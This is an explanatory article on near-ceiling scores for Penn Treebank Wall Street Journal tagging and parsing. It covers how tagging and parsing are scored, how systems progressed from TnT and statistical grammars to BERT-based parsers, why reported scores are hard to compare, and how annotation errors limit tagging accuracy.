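# Benchmark saturation in NLP: what near-ceiling scores on Wall Street Journal tagging and parsing can and cannot show

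## The Penn Treebank, its two tasks and how they are scored

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with programs for handling human language. NLP researchers compare programs on benchmarks, which are sets of texts for which people have already settled the right answers (the gold standard). A program's score measures how closely its answers match the gold standard, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks programs by their scores on one benchmark. After some years the top scores tend to bunch together. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when they can no longer reliably tell the best programs apart and those programs score near the highest mark the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnant when they cannot tell the best programs apart but all of them score far below that mark.

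Two long-running leaderboards use the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that a group at the University of Pennsylvania began to annotate in 1989. They rank two kinds of program: taggers, which give each word its part of speech, and parsers, which work out how the words of a sentence fit together. The best taggers now match about 97.7 per cent of the treebank's labels and the best parsers score about 96 out of 100, so a new system's score usually differs from its rivals' by a few dozen to a few hundred words or phrases.

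### What the treebank contains

A treebank is a body of text in which every sentence is labeled with its grammatical structure as a tree. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes the Penn Treebank after its first three years. It then held 4.9 million tokens with part-of-speech labels, and 2.9 million of these also had trees. A token is a word or a punctuation mark, and the treebank splits contractions, so *won't* counts as two. Dow Jones newswire made up 3.1 million of the tokens. The rest came from the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American prose, and from scientific abstracts, IBM manuals, radio transcripts and Department of Agriculture bulletins. The project ran until 1996, and Taylor, Marcus and Santorini put its final output at about 7 million tagged words and 3 million parsed ones.

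A result "on the Penn Treebank" nearly always means one on the Wall Street Journal part of the third release, *Treebank-3*, by Marcus, Santorini and colleagues (1999). This part contains about a million words of the newspaper's text from 1989, in 2,499 stories that the project chose from a collection of 98,732. The stories are divided into 25 sections, numbered 00 to 24.

### Tagging

Take the sentence *I prefer the morning flight through Denver*, an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Dependency Parsing*, a chapter of their textbook. With Penn tags it reads:

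I/PRP prefer/VBP the/DT morning/NN flight/NN through/IN Denver/NNP ./.

PRP marks a personal pronoun, VBP a present-tense verb outside the third person singular, DT a determiner, NN a singular common noun, IN a preposition and NNP a singular proper noun. The full stop is its own tag.

The 1993 tagset has 36 tags for words and 12 for punctuation and currency signs, fewer than the 87 simple tags of the Brown Corpus. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz dropped distinctions that a user could recover from the word itself or from the tree. Forms of *have*, *be* and *do* therefore get the same tags as other verbs. IN covers both prepositions and subordinating conjunctions such as *because*, which can be told apart in the tree because a preposition comes before a noun phrase or another prepositional phrase and a conjunction comes before a clause. But they split one Brown category in two. An uninflected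 verb is VB when it is an infinitive or an imperative and VBP when it is in the present tense, so *prefer* is VBP in *I prefer* but VB in *I would prefer*.

A tagger thus has to look at the neighbouring words, and some of the choices are subtle even for people. The annotators' manual, Santorini's *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project* (1990), has a long chapter on them. In *she told off her friends*, *off* is a particle (RP) because it can also follow the object, as in *she told her friends off*. In *she stepped off the train*, *off* cannot follow the object, so it is tagged IN. *That* is tagged IN in *the fact that you're here*, but in *a man that I know* it is tagged WDT, like *which*.

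*We need to talk about standard splits* (Gorman and Bedrick, 2019) reports the three usual scores for taggers. Token accuracy is the share of tokens that receive the gold label. Sentence accuracy is the share of sentences in which every token receives the gold label. Out-of-vocabulary (OOV) accuracy is token accuracy counted only on words that never occur in the training data. If a tagger's only mistake in the Denver sentence is labelling *prefer* as VB, it gets seven of the eight tokens right, so its token accuracy on that sentence is 87.5 per cent and its sentence accuracy is zero.

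### Phrases and links

A constituency parser groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. The evidence that some words form a phrase (a constituent) is that they behave as a unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, point out that *three parties from Brooklyn* can stand before a verb such as *arrive*, while *from* alone cannot. In the bracket notation of the treebank, without the word tags, the Denver sentence is:

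```
(S (NP I)
   (VP prefer
       (NP (NP the morning flight)
           (PP through
               (NP Denver))))
   .)
```

S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and PP a prepositional phrase. There are seven phrases in all. The treebank leaves *the morning flight* flat, without marking *morning flight* as a unit, partly to save labour. Annotators made the trees by correcting a program's draft, and Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz found that they got through 100 to 200 more words an hour when the draft left out such detail.

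The usual score, bracketing F1, compares the parser's phrases with the gold ones. A phrase counts as correct if the gold tree has a phrase with the same first word, the same last word and the same label. Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, recall is the share of the gold phrases that the parser found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a parser hangs *through Denver* on the verb:

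```
(S (NP I)
   (VP prefer
       (NP the morning flight)
       (PP through
           (NP Denver)))
   .)
```

All six phrases in this tree are also in the gold tree, so precision is 100 per cent. The gold tree has a seventh phrase, *the morning flight through Denver*, which the parser missed, so recall is 6/7, or 85.7 per cent, and F1 is 92.3. The parser attached *through Denver* to the verb instead of to *flight*, which changes the meaning of the sentence, but this lowers F1 by less than eight points.

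Suppose another parser gets the attachment right but draws an extra phrase around *morning flight*. Seven of its eight phrases are correct, recall is 100 per cent, and F1 is 93.3. Jurafsky and Martin include the same phrase in their own tree for this sentence. A defensible analysis here lowers F1 nearly as much as a misreading does, because F1 measures agreement with the treebank's conventions, whatever their linguistic merit.

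The scoring program, almost always EVALB, adds up the phrases of all sentences in a test set before it calculates precision and recall. It implements a set of measures from 1991 called PARSEVAL. As parsing researchers normally configure it, EVALB discards punctuation before it compares phrases, so the full stop in the example doesn't count. It also ignores the word tags, which are scored separately, and the treebank's empty elements, which mark such things as the understood subject of an infinitive. It strips function labels too, so a noun phrase marked as a subject (NP-SBJ) is scored simply as NP. An F1 of 96 therefore measures only how well a parser recovers the boundaries and basic labels of phrases. *jp-evalb* (2024) notes that a variant of the script does take function labels into account. The paper itself addresses a different weakness by aligning words and sentences where the parser's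 text and the gold text do not match.

A dependency parser draws no phrases at all. It links each word to one other word, its head, and names the relation between them. One word, usually the main verb, has no head and is the root. The Denver sentence comes out like this:

| Word | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| I | prefer | subject |
| prefer | none | root |
| the | flight | determiner |
| morning | flight | compound |
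| flight | prefer | object |
| through | Denver | case marker |
| Denver | flight | nominal modifier |

Dependency grammars link a verb directly to its subject and object, which are some steps away from it in a phrase tree. Jurafsky and Martin give this as one reason dependency grammars are now more common in NLP.

Scoring dependencies is simpler than scoring phrases. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words with the right head, and the labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share with both the right head and the right relation. Evaluations on the Penn Treebank usually skip punctuation here too. The misreading that lowered F1 by 7.7 points gives one of the seven words, *Denver*, the wrong head, so both attachment scores are 6/7, or 85.7 per cent. A point of F1 and a point of UAS therefore do not represent the same amount of error. The two attachment scores differ in the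 textbook's example, *Book me the flight through Houston*, where a parser correctly links *flight* to *book* but under the wrong relation, and gives *me* the wrong head. Five of the six words have the right head, for a UAS of 83.3 per cent, but only four also have the right relation, for an LAS of 66.7 per cent.

Programs made most of the English dependency trees behind these scores by converting phrase trees, using rules that pick out the head word of each phrase. A mistake in a Penn phrase tree can therefore pass into the dependency gold standard, and the conversion rules can add more mistakes.

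### The standard splits

A program that learns from labelled text needs separate text for its test. Researchers therefore cut the corpus into a training part, from which the program learns, a development part, on which its makers adjust its settings, and a test part for the final score. When a whole field uses the same cut, it is a standard split. The two tasks have different ones:

| Task | Training | Development | Test |
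|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | sections 00–18 (38,219 sentences) | sections 19–21 (5,527 sentences) | sections 22–24 (5,462 sentences) |
| Parsing | sections 02–21 | section 22 | section 23 |

Michael Collins introduced the tagging split in 2002. Its training set has 912,344 tokens and its test set 129,654. The parsing test set is less than half as large, at about 2,400 sentences. Manning (2011), in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, suspects that parsing researchers left out sections 00 and 01 because the annotators were still learning the job when they labelled them. His impression is that the tags there are considerably worse than elsewhere. The tagging split includes both sections in its training set. Parsers also train on sections 19 to 21, which tagging researchers hold back for development.

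Gorman and Bedrick formally state the rule for comparing two systems, which is to prefer one to the other if and only if it scores higher on the test part. The field has come to define "state of the art" as the best score on a standard split. The rule sets no minimum margin, so one more correct token is enough to rank one tagger above another, although a tenth of a percentage point is 130 tokens. OOV accuracy depends on far fewer words. Only 3,649 of the test tokens are unknown, so a full point of OOV accuracy is about 36 tokens and changes token accuracy by 0.03 of a point.

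### What token accuracy hides

Manning observes that a tagger earns a point for every punctuation mark and for every other token that can have only one tag. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, report that 86 per cent of the distinct words in the Wall Street Journal text take only one tag. The ambiguous words are common, though (*back* can take six different tags), and make up 55 per cent of running text. On the other 45 per cent of tokens, a tagger that knows the word has no choice to make.

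In most of the remaining cases, one tag is much more likely than the others. The word *a* can be a determiner or the name of a letter, but it is nearly always a determiner. A program that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag in training scores about 92 per cent on sections 22 to 24. If it tags all the unambiguous tokens correctly, it is right on about 85 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

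So useful scores fall within a narrow range, and the usual way of quoting them makes progress look smaller than it is. Manning's best tagger reached 97.32 per cent on the uncorrected test set, only five points above the program that ignores context, but it cut the number of wrong tags from roughly 10,400 to 3,500.

The same scale also makes the remaining failures look rarer than they are. The test sentences average 23.7 tokens. If each token independently had a 97.32 per cent chance of being right, a sentence of that length would have about a 52 per cent chance (0.9732^23.7) of being entirely right. By the same calculation, the program that ignores context would get about one sentence in seven entirely right.

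Manning observed a sentence accuracy of 56.9 per cent, slightly higher than it would be if tagging errors were independent. Part of the difference arises because sentences vary in length, and short ones raise the average more than long ones lower it. If lengths have a standard deviation of about eleven tokens, which is plausible for newspaper prose, the accuracy predicted under independence rises to about 55 per cent. The remaining two points suggest that errors cluster, so a sentence with one wrong tag is more likely than most to contain another. The 3,500 or so wrong tags fell in about 2,350 sentences, an average of about 1.5 per affected sentence.

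A tagger that gets more than 97 per cent of tokens right still makes at least one mistake in more than 40 per cent of sentences. Manning thinks sentence accuracy is the more realistic measure, since one wrong tag can mislead a dependency parser that takes the tags as input.

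## 1995 to 2026: how tagging and parsing scores rose and levelled off

A tagger that gives every word its most frequent tag is correct about 92 per cent of the time. Doing better requires evidence beyond the word itself, and the taggers of the next two decades differed mainly in what evidence they could use.

### Taggers

A hidden Markov model treats a sentence as the output of a random process that generates each tag based on the two tags before it, then generates a word based on that tag. The probabilities come from the training text, which shows, for example, how often a present-tense verb follows a pronoun and how often a present-tense verb is *prefer*. To tag a new sentence, the program looks for the tag sequence with the largest product of these probabilities. In *I prefer the morning flight*, it tags *prefer* as a present-tense verb (VBP) rather than an infinitive (VB) because an infinitive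 hardly ever comes straight after *I*.

Thorsten Brants described the best-known tagger of this kind in *TnT* (2000), short for Trigrams'n'Tags. Many valid sequences of three tags never occur in the training text, so TnT smooths its counts by combining those for three tags with those for two and for one. It guesses the tag of an unseen word from the word's ending, since a new word in *-able* is probably an adjective. Brants expected readers to be surprised at how simple the model was. An independent comparison of seven taggers in 1999 had already found TnT both the most accurate and the fastest. Gorman and Bedrick give its score on the standard split as 96.46 per cent. The split dates from 2002, so the figure must come from a later run than Brants's own.

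A hidden Markov model cannot easily use other clues, such as the next word. In 1996 Adwait Ratnaparkhi published a maximum-entropy tagger, which estimates the probability of a tag directly from a list of clues, called features. "The previous word is *the*" is one feature, and "the word ends in *-ing*" is another. Each feature has a weight for each tag, and features may overlap. On the Penn Treebank, TnT did at least as well as Ratnaparkhi's tagger, so the added flexibility did not immediately improve accuracy. Manning later built a simple tagger of this kind, with features for the current, previous and next word and the two previous tags, which reached 96.92 per cent on the development sections.

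In 2002, Michael Collins kept Ratnaparkhi's features but changed how the program learns their weights. His perceptron tagger works through the training sentences one at a time. When its best guess for a sentence is wrong, it raises the weights of the features in the gold answer and lowers the weights of the features in its guess. At the end, it averages the weights over the whole run. The tagger scored 97.11 per cent.

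All these taggers work from left to right and condition each tag on the tags before it, though the following tag can matter just as much. The 2003 Stanford tagger, by Kristina Toutanova, Dan Klein, Manning and Yoram Singer, uses a bidirectional dependency network, in which each tag depends on the tags on both sides. It scored 97.21 per cent on the test sections.

By 2011 Manning had raised this to 97.32, and the separate steps show that features had little left to add. Retraining the 2003 design gave 97.26, which he put down to a few bug fixes by a colleague. A wider window of words and some features for word shape (*Mexico* becomes Xxxxx, *IA-64* becomes XX-dd) brought 97.29. The last 0.03 came from grouping words that occur in similar surroundings, which a program had learned from about 300 million words of unlabelled text. The bug fixes raised the score more than either of the other two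 steps. The shapes and word groups removed 13 per cent of the errors on unknown words in the development sections, but unknown words are so rare that this came to about 64 tokens out of 131,768.

Two other taggers from these years refined the same approach. LAPOS (2011) looks one step ahead before choosing a tag, and NLP4J (2016) builds useful combinations of features automatically.

Flair, which Alan Akbik, Duncan Blythe and Roland Vollgraf published in 2018, has no hand-made features. It mainly consists of two recurrent neural networks, one reading the sentence forwards and the other backwards, which give each word a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects the whole sentence. A last layer, a conditional random field (CRF), adds scores for pairs of adjacent tags and picks the best tag sequence for the sentence. Flair also introduced a new kind of input, called contextual string embeddings.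 Akbik and colleagues first trained a network on unlabelled text to predict the next character, and Flair uses this network's internal state around each word to describe the word. These embeddings depend on the sentence, so *back* the noun and *back* the adverb already have different descriptions when tagging starts.

Gorman and Bedrick list the published scores of six taggers on the standard split:

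| Tagger | Year | Token accuracy | Wrong tags in 129,654 | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TnT | 2000 | 96.46 | 4,590 | two previous tags, word endings |
| Collins | 2002 | 97.11 | 3,750 | perceptron training |
| LAPOS | 2011 | 97.22 | 3,600 | one step of lookahead |
| Stanford | 2011 | 97.32 | 3,470 | tags on both sides, groups of similar words |
| NLP4J | 2016 | 97.64 | 3,060 | automatic combinations of features |
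| Flair | 2018 | 97.85 | 2,790 | whole sentence, character model from unlabelled text |

### Grammars and rerankers

Early statistical parsers used a grammar, a list of rules such as VP → VBP NP ("a verb phrase can consist of a present-tense verb and a noun phrase"). Each rule had a probability, taken from its frequency in the treebank, and a tree's probability was the product of its rules' probabilities. The parser worked through every stretch of words in the sentence, from short to long, and recorded the best analysis of each in a chart. This let it find the most probable tree without listing every tree.

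In *I prefer the morning flight through Denver*, a parser using such a grammar decides whether *through Denver* belongs to *flight* or to *prefer* by comparing the probabilities of two rules, one that adds a prepositional phrase to a noun phrase and one that adds it to a verb phrase. The weakness is that these probabilities are the same whatever the noun and the verb.

Hou and Li (2025), in *Dynamic Head Selection for Neural Lexicalized Constituency Parsing*, trace lexicalised grammars to David Magerman's work in 1995 and to the parsers that Eugene Charniak and Michael Collins developed from the mid-1990s. These grammars label every phrase with its head word, so S → NP VP is replaced by rules such as S[*barks*] → NP[*dog*] VP[*barks*]. The rules can then reflect that *flight* takes a phrase with *through* more readily than *prefer* does. But they become very specific, and a million words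 of newspaper text contain few of the word pairs that a parser will need.

Split-category grammars leave the words out but divide the treebank's categories into finer ones. Subject noun phrases, for instance, are much more likely to be pronouns than object noun phrases are, so it helps to put the two in separate categories. Klein and Manning split categories by hand in 2003, and Slav Petrov and Klein's Berkeley parser found the splits automatically. Hou and Li note that such grammars matched or beat lexicalised ones, often with less complexity. Many of the most useful splits were of part-of-speech tags, so Manning tried the same idea on tagging, but found it largely a waste of time.

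A reranker is a second model that chooses among the most likely trees from a parser. It uses features of the whole tree, which grammar rules cannot express because each rule covers only a phrase and its immediate parts. The BLLIP parser, by Charniak and Mark Johnson, combines a lexicalised parser with a reranker.

Published scores for these systems come from different set-ups, but Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019) ran several of them side by side in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*. They used only parsers trained on the Wall Street Journal sections, with no extra text. On section 23, the Berkeley parser scored an F1 of 90.06 and BLLIP scored 91.48.

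### Neural parsers

The first neural parsers used no grammar. In *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues treated parsing as translation. Their network read the sentence, then wrote out the tree as a string of brackets and labels, one symbol at a time. Trained only on the treebank, it scored 88.3, below the Berkeley parser.

Transition-based parsers also work through a sentence step by step, but they build the tree as they go. They keep a stack of finished pieces, and at each step a network chooses whether to take in the next word, name a new phrase, or close the current phrase. A top-down parser names a phrase before building any of its parts, a bottom-up parser after building all of them, and an in-order parser after building the first. Fried and colleagues trained the in-order parser of Jiangming Liu and Yue Zhang five times and got an average of 91.47. That only matched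 BLLIP, whose reranker dates from 2005, although Chris Dyer and colleagues had already reported 92.4 for their top-down neural parser in 2016.

The neural chart parser of Nikita Kitaev and Klein (2018) did better. Its encoder, the part that turns words into vectors, uses self-attention, which means that it computes each word's vector as a weighted mixture of information from every word in the sentence. A small network then gives each stretch of words a score for each possible label. The score of a whole tree is simply the sum over its phrases:

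s(T) = Σ s(i, j, l),

where i and j mark where a phrase begins and ends and l is its label. The parser then finds the tree with the highest total, with the same kind of chart that the grammar-based parsers used. Nothing in the formula links one phrase to another, except that together they must form a tree. In the comparison by Fried and colleagues it averaged 93.27.

Then came pre-training. BERT is a large self-attention network that Google researchers trained on books and Wikipedia to fill in words they had hidden. Fried and colleagues put it in place of the parser's own encoder and continued its training on the treebank, a step called fine-tuning. The chart parser rose from 93.27 to 95.64, which removed 35.2 per cent of its errors. The in-order parser gained even more:

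| Parser | F1 on section 23 | Gold phrases missed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley (split categories) | 90.06 | 4,400 |
| In-order (neural, transition-based) | 91.47 | 3,800 |
| BLLIP (lexicalised, with reranker) | 91.48 | 3,800 |
| Chart (neural, self-attention) | 93.27 | 3,000 |
| Chart with BERT | 95.64 | 1,900 |
| In-order with BERT | 95.71 | 1,900 |

Before BERT the two neural designs were 1.8 points apart. With BERT the gap was 0.07, and it had changed sides.

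Park, Huang and Jo (2026), in *A generalized transition framework for identifying reduction domains in non-binary constituency parsing*, rebuilt a top-down, an in-order and a bottom-up parser inside one modern pipeline. The original papers had reported scores of 92.4, 91.8 and 91.7, respectively. The rebuilt versions averaged 94.86, 95.04 and 94.90, so the gaps shrank and the in-order parser moved from second place to first. Most of the differences between published parsers of the 2010s may therefore have come from the rest of the system rather than the parsing method.

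Hou and Li brought back lexicalisation by adding head words to a parser that uses BERT. With heads chosen by traditional rules, the parser scored 95.77, slightly below the 95.81 it scored without heads. When it learned the heads during training, it scored 96.02. Head words were the main source of progress in the 1990s, but here they added at most about 0.2 of a point.

Since 2019, scores have risen mostly because of better encoders. Bauer and Manning (2025), in *High-Accuracy Transition-Based Constituency Parsing*, cite a parser by Kim and colleagues (2023) that scored 95.86 with BERT and 96.47 with XLNet, a later pre-trained network. Bauer and Manning's own parser went from 95.95 with BERT to 96.40 with Electra, a network pre-trained to spot words that another network had swapped in. Adding an attention layer made no real difference on English when they trained on the full treebank (96.37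 with it and 96.40 without, on the development section).

### Why pre-training helped parsing more than tagging

Flair gained 0.21 of a point over NLP4J, the best earlier tagger in the table, while the chart parser gained 2.37 points from BERT. The tagging gain is smaller partly because a tagger at 97.64 has less than 2.4 points left to gain. But the relative gains differ too. Flair made 9 per cent fewer errors than NLP4J and 20 per cent fewer than the Stanford tagger. Even if pre-training accounted for all of that reduction, and the recurrent networks for none, it would have removed a smaller share of the errors than the 35 per cent it removed in parsing.

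The most likely reason is that a tagger can already learn from the treebank most of what unlabelled text could add. A tag depends mainly on the word and its close neighbours, and the training sections contain 912,344 examples. Only 2.8 per cent of the test tokens are words that never occur in those sections. Manning examined a sample of 100 of his tagger's errors and traced fewer than a tenth to words that were new or had never occurred in training with the right tag. He expected unlabelled text to help with only about half of these, because once a word has occurred several times with one tag, its context can rarely outweigh that evidence.

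Attachment, such as whether *through Denver* goes with *flight* or *prefer*, depends on what the words mean and how people combine them, and 40,000 training sentences contain few examples of any particular combination. Pretraining a network on thousands of books gives it many more. Two results fit this account. Fried and colleagues found that BERT, whose word vectors depend on the context, removed 49.7 per cent of the in-order parser's errors, while older embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, removed 7.7 per cent. The errors that remain are also mostly about which words belong together. In the rebuilt parsers of Park and colleagues, about 5.4 per cent of the gold phrases had no counterpart with the same boundaries, while another 0.8 per cent had the right boundaries but the wrong label.

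The quality of the gold standard probably matters too. Manning judged that the annotators had drawn the trees much more carefully and consistently than they had assigned the tags. Training on more text cannot help a tagger predict a label that one annotator chose and another would not have.

### What a tenth of a point is worth

In tagging, a tenth of a point is about 130 words. In parsing, Park and colleagues' counts add up to 44,276 gold phrases in section 23. When precision and recall are nearly equal, F1 behaves like a simple percentage, so a tenth of a point is about 44 phrases.

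Manning wrote in 2011 that even if better machine learning raised tagging accuracy from 97.3 to 97.5 per cent, the field would have solved only about a sixth of the remaining errors in a decade. That fraction covers the whole decade and implies a starting accuracy of about 97.0 per cent, since removing a sixth of a 3 per cent error rate leaves 2.5 per cent. The step from 97.3 to 97.5 alone would cut the error rate from 2.7 to 2.5 per cent, removing one error in thirteen or fourteen, or about 260 words in the test set.

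Taggers did make that step and went somewhat further. Published accuracy rose by 0.74 percentage points from Collins in 2002 to Flair in 2018. That removed a quarter of the errors, with about 960 more words tagged correctly on the test set, or 60 per year.

Progress in parsing slowed unevenly, with a large gain between 2017 and 2019. According to OpenCodePapers, a website that collects benchmark results, the first parser with a Transformer, the type of self-attention network that BERT also uses, scored 92.7 in 2017, and a parser with XLNet scored 96.33 in July 2019. Errors halved in those two years. Over the next six years, the best score for a single parser rose from 96.33 to 96.61, a gain of about 124 phrases, or 8 per cent of the remaining errors.

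As accuracy rises, each tenth of a point becomes a larger share of the remaining errors. A tenth of a point is about 130 words, which is about one error in eighty at 92 per cent accuracy and one in twenty-one at Flair's level. A paper can therefore truthfully report a respectable cut in the error rate when its system differs from the previous one on only a hundred words.

Systems with nearly the same score can also produce quite different output. With BERT, the chart parser and the in-order parser were 0.07 apart in F1, or about 30 phrases, but the chart parser got 55.1 per cent of the section 23 sentences entirely right and the in-order parser 57.1 per cent, a gap of nearly 50 sentences. Fried and colleagues attribute this to the in-order parser's use of the phrases it has already built, which makes its decisions within a sentence more consistent. Park and colleagues compared pairs of parsers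 whose average scores were at most 0.2 apart and found that the two parsers in a pair produced the same phrases for only 60 to 65 per cent of the sentences.

The remaining errors are also unevenly spread. All six parsers in that study scored between 95.5 and 96.1 on sentences of up to ten tokens and between 92.0 and 92.5 on sentences of more than forty. They scored only 81 to 82 on phrases with five or more immediate parts, though this was on a stricter measure that also requires the right number of parts.

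### Where the records stand

The highest published tagging score among the systems Gorman and Bedrick examined is 97.85 per cent. Higher scores may have been published, because they included only taggers whose software and data they could get. When they retrained Flair, it scored 97.74, so 97.7 is a fair summary of what the best taggers achieve.

The highest published parsing scores appear to be Bauer and Manning's, 96.61 for a single parser and 96.70 for five parsers that vote on each action. Both depend on extra training trees. Bauer and Manning ran ten parsers, in two groups of different design, on text from Wikipedia and kept a sentence only when the two groups produced the same tree. They removed the sentences on which all ten parsers agreed, 69 per cent of the English ones, because easy sentences added little to training. Training on the rest raised the single parser from 96.40 to 96.61,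 a gain of about 90 phrases. Without the extra trees, it scores slightly below the 96.47 of Kim and colleagues.

Parsers that treat parsing as translation have meanwhile improved. *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid, 2026) trains BART, a network pre-trained to write text as well as read it, to copy out a sentence with phrase markers inserted. For *the morning flight*, it writes *the*, then a marker that opens a noun phrase, then *morning flight*, then a marker that closes the phrase. Its best test score is 96.24, an average of three runs that varied by only 0.02. Vinyals and colleagues had started at 88.3, and the best earlier parser of this kind had reached 95.84. Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid consider their result on a par with the XLNet parsers in their comparison, which scored 96.33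 to 96.40, though it is about 40 phrases below the lowest of them. Their table leaves out the 96.47 of 2023 and the record of 96.61 from 2025, which is 0.37 of a point, or about 160 phrases, above their result.

### Scores that don't compare

Many of the gaps between scores in tables like this one are smaller than the differences that come from how the scores were obtained. The most common problem is extra data. OpenCodePapers gives Vinyals and colleagues 92.1, nearly four points above their 88.3, because it lists a version that was also trained on text outside the treebank. The site ranks such systems together with those trained on the treebank alone. Cui, Yang and Zhang (2021) are more careful in *Investigating Non-local Features for Neural Constituency Parsing*. For a 2019 parser by Junru Zhou and Hai Zhao, they give 95.72 for the ordinary version and 95.84, with an asterisk, for one also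 trained on dependency trees. Hou and Li's table gives only the 95.84 and doesn't mark it.

Retraining the same design can also change its score by as much as a new idea does. Kitaev and colleagues reported 95.59 for their chart parser with BERT, Fried and colleagues averaged 95.64 over five runs, and Cui and colleagues got 95.72. These scores span 0.13 of a point, or nearly 60 phrases. Cui and colleagues' own method scored 95.92, which is 0.33 above the published figure but only 0.20 above their own retrained baseline, the fairer comparison.

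The gap can be much larger when the training set-up also changes. Park, Jo and Huang (2026), in *Non-Binary Bottom-Up Constituency Parsing Without Arity Actions*, reported 92.45 in July for their version of a bottom-up parser from 2019. In November they reported 94.90 for the same design with a different training set-up. They had warned in July that published scores are only reference points, because the systems differ in architecture, data preparation and training.

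Scores also depend on the scoring program. The July paper reports a score of 94.11 for one of its parsers with EVALB and 93.64 with *jp-evalb*, which counts punctuation. Hou and Li list eight parsers that use BERT, published from 2019 to 2025, with scores between 95.59 and 96.04. The difference between the two scoring programs is about as large as that range.

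## 2011: what the last three per cent of tagging errors consist of

New features and unlabelled text had together raised the accuracy of Manning's tagger by only 0.06 percentage points, so he turned to the remaining errors. He took 100 of the tagger's mistakes in section 19, part of the development text, and sorted them into seven classes according to why the tagger's label differed from the gold label. Many were hard to classify, and when an error seemed to belong to two classes, he counted half of it in each.

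| Class | Share (%) | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lexicon gap | 4.5 | *a 60 % slash in the common stock dividend* | *slash* is a noun here but occurs only as a verb in the training text |
| 2. Unknown word | 4.5 | *substandard construction* | *substandard* never occurs in the training text, and the tagger took it for a noun |
| 3. Could plausibly get right | 16.0 | *market players overnight in Tokyo began bidding* | *overnight* is an adverb, but the tagger chose adjective |
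| 4. Difficult linguistics | 19.5 | *They set up absurd situations* | *set* can be present or past, and only the wider story settles which |
| 5. Underspecified or unclear | 12.0 | *discontinued operations* | *discontinued* can pass as an adjective or a participle |
| 6. Gold standard inconsistent, or no rule | 28.0 | *in the '30s* | annotators used the number tag (CD) and the plural noun tag (NNS) almost equally often |
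| 7. Gold standard wrong | 15.5 | *Our market got hit a lot harder* | an annotator tagged *hit* as a base form (VB), but it is a past participle (VBN) |

Manning presumed that most of the previous decade's progress had come from class 3, where a few neighbouring words or tags can be enough to determine the right tag. He thought some further gains were possible there, but many of these cases border on class 4, where a tagger that sees only nearby words can be right only by luck. He put classes 3 and 4 together at less than a third of the errors, though the percentages he gave for them add up to 35.5.

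Classes 6 and 7, which make up 43.5 per cent of the errors, come from faults in the gold standard. For *the '30s*, Manning thinks NNS is the right tag, but the tagging manual gave no rule and the annotators were inconsistent, so any tagger will match them only about half the time. If a stricter manual also settled some of the unclear cases in class 5, more than half of the errors might be annotation problems. Manning concluded that the easiest way to raise tagging accuracy was to improve the data.

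The last three classes are easy to confuse, but the definitions in *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) help to distinguish them. A label is incorrect if the word has one true label and the annotator assigned another. A word is ambiguous if at least two labels are valid in its context, like *visiting* in *They were visiting relatives*. Labels are inconsistent if annotators resolved the same choice differently in similar places. Unlike an incorrect label, an inconsistency can't be identified from a single occurrence.

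### Earlier evidence against the gold standard

The 43.5 per cent figure is based on one person's judgement of 100 cases. But other researchers had found the same kind of errors in quite different ways, and the first to do so found them by accident.

Ratnaparkhi noticed in *A Maximum Entropy Model for Part-Of-Speech Tagging* (1996) that his tagger kept failing on a few common words. Even on its own training text, it tagged *about* as a preposition 393 times where the gold tag was adverb. He wrote extra features for 29 such words, but accuracy on his development text rose only from 96.43 to 96.49 per cent, and errors on *about* rose from 110 to 120. He then plotted the gold tags of *about* article by article and found that the mix of prepositions and adverbs changed exactly where the annotator changed. Eight other words, including *up*, *chief* and *yen*, showed a similar bias.

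Ratnaparkhi then trained and tested the tagger only on articles that one annotator had labelled. It scored 97.04 per cent, 0.6 points higher, with 40 per cent less training text. The test articles were different, so some of the gain may have come from easier text. The special features still added only 0.09 points, and he suspected that either they needed more work or even the one annotator had been inconsistent.

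In *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation* (2003), Dickinson and Meurers used inconsistent tags to find errors. Their program finds sequences of words that occur more than once in the corpus and contain a word tagged differently in different places. In the phrase *to ward off a hostile takeover attempt by two European shipping concerns*, for example, *off* is tagged as a preposition in one copy and a particle in another. The longer the identical sequence, the less likely it is that both tags are right. One sentence about the *Journal*'s centennial year appears 14 times, with *centennial* tagged as an adjective in four copies and a noun in ten.

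The program found 2,495 such variations in stretches of six words or more. Dickinson and Meurers checked them all by hand and judged 2,436 to be errors. Of the 59 real ambiguities, 57 involved the first or last word of the stretch, where the text just outside it could still differ. *Joined*, for example, is a participle in one place because *has* comes right before the stretch.

Correcting the errors meant changing 4,417 tags, about 0.4 per cent of the corpus, but the method can find errors only in text that repeats. It also does not determine which tag is right. In 140 of the variations, the tags clearly should agree, but the manual did not specify which one to use. For example, *Brothers* in *Salomon Brothers* is tagged as a singular proper noun 42 times and as a plural one 30 times. Where the manual did give a rule, annotators often broke it. Hyphenated modifiers such as *stock-index*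 in *stock-index futures* should be tagged as adjectives, and Dickinson and Meurers counted 8,605 that were. They also counted 2,466 hyphenated words tagged as nouns before another noun, most of which break the rule.

A third route was boosting, which trains many weak programs in turn and lets them vote. After each round, boosting gives more weight to the examples that the latest program got wrong, so that the next one concentrates on them. An example that contradicts the rest of the data keeps gaining weight. *Boosting Applied to Tagging and PP Attachment* (Abney, Schapire and Singer, 1999) listed the words that gained the most weight in boosting a tagger, and all but two were annotators' mistakes. One exception was *have* in the odd phrase *a lot of have and have-not markets*.

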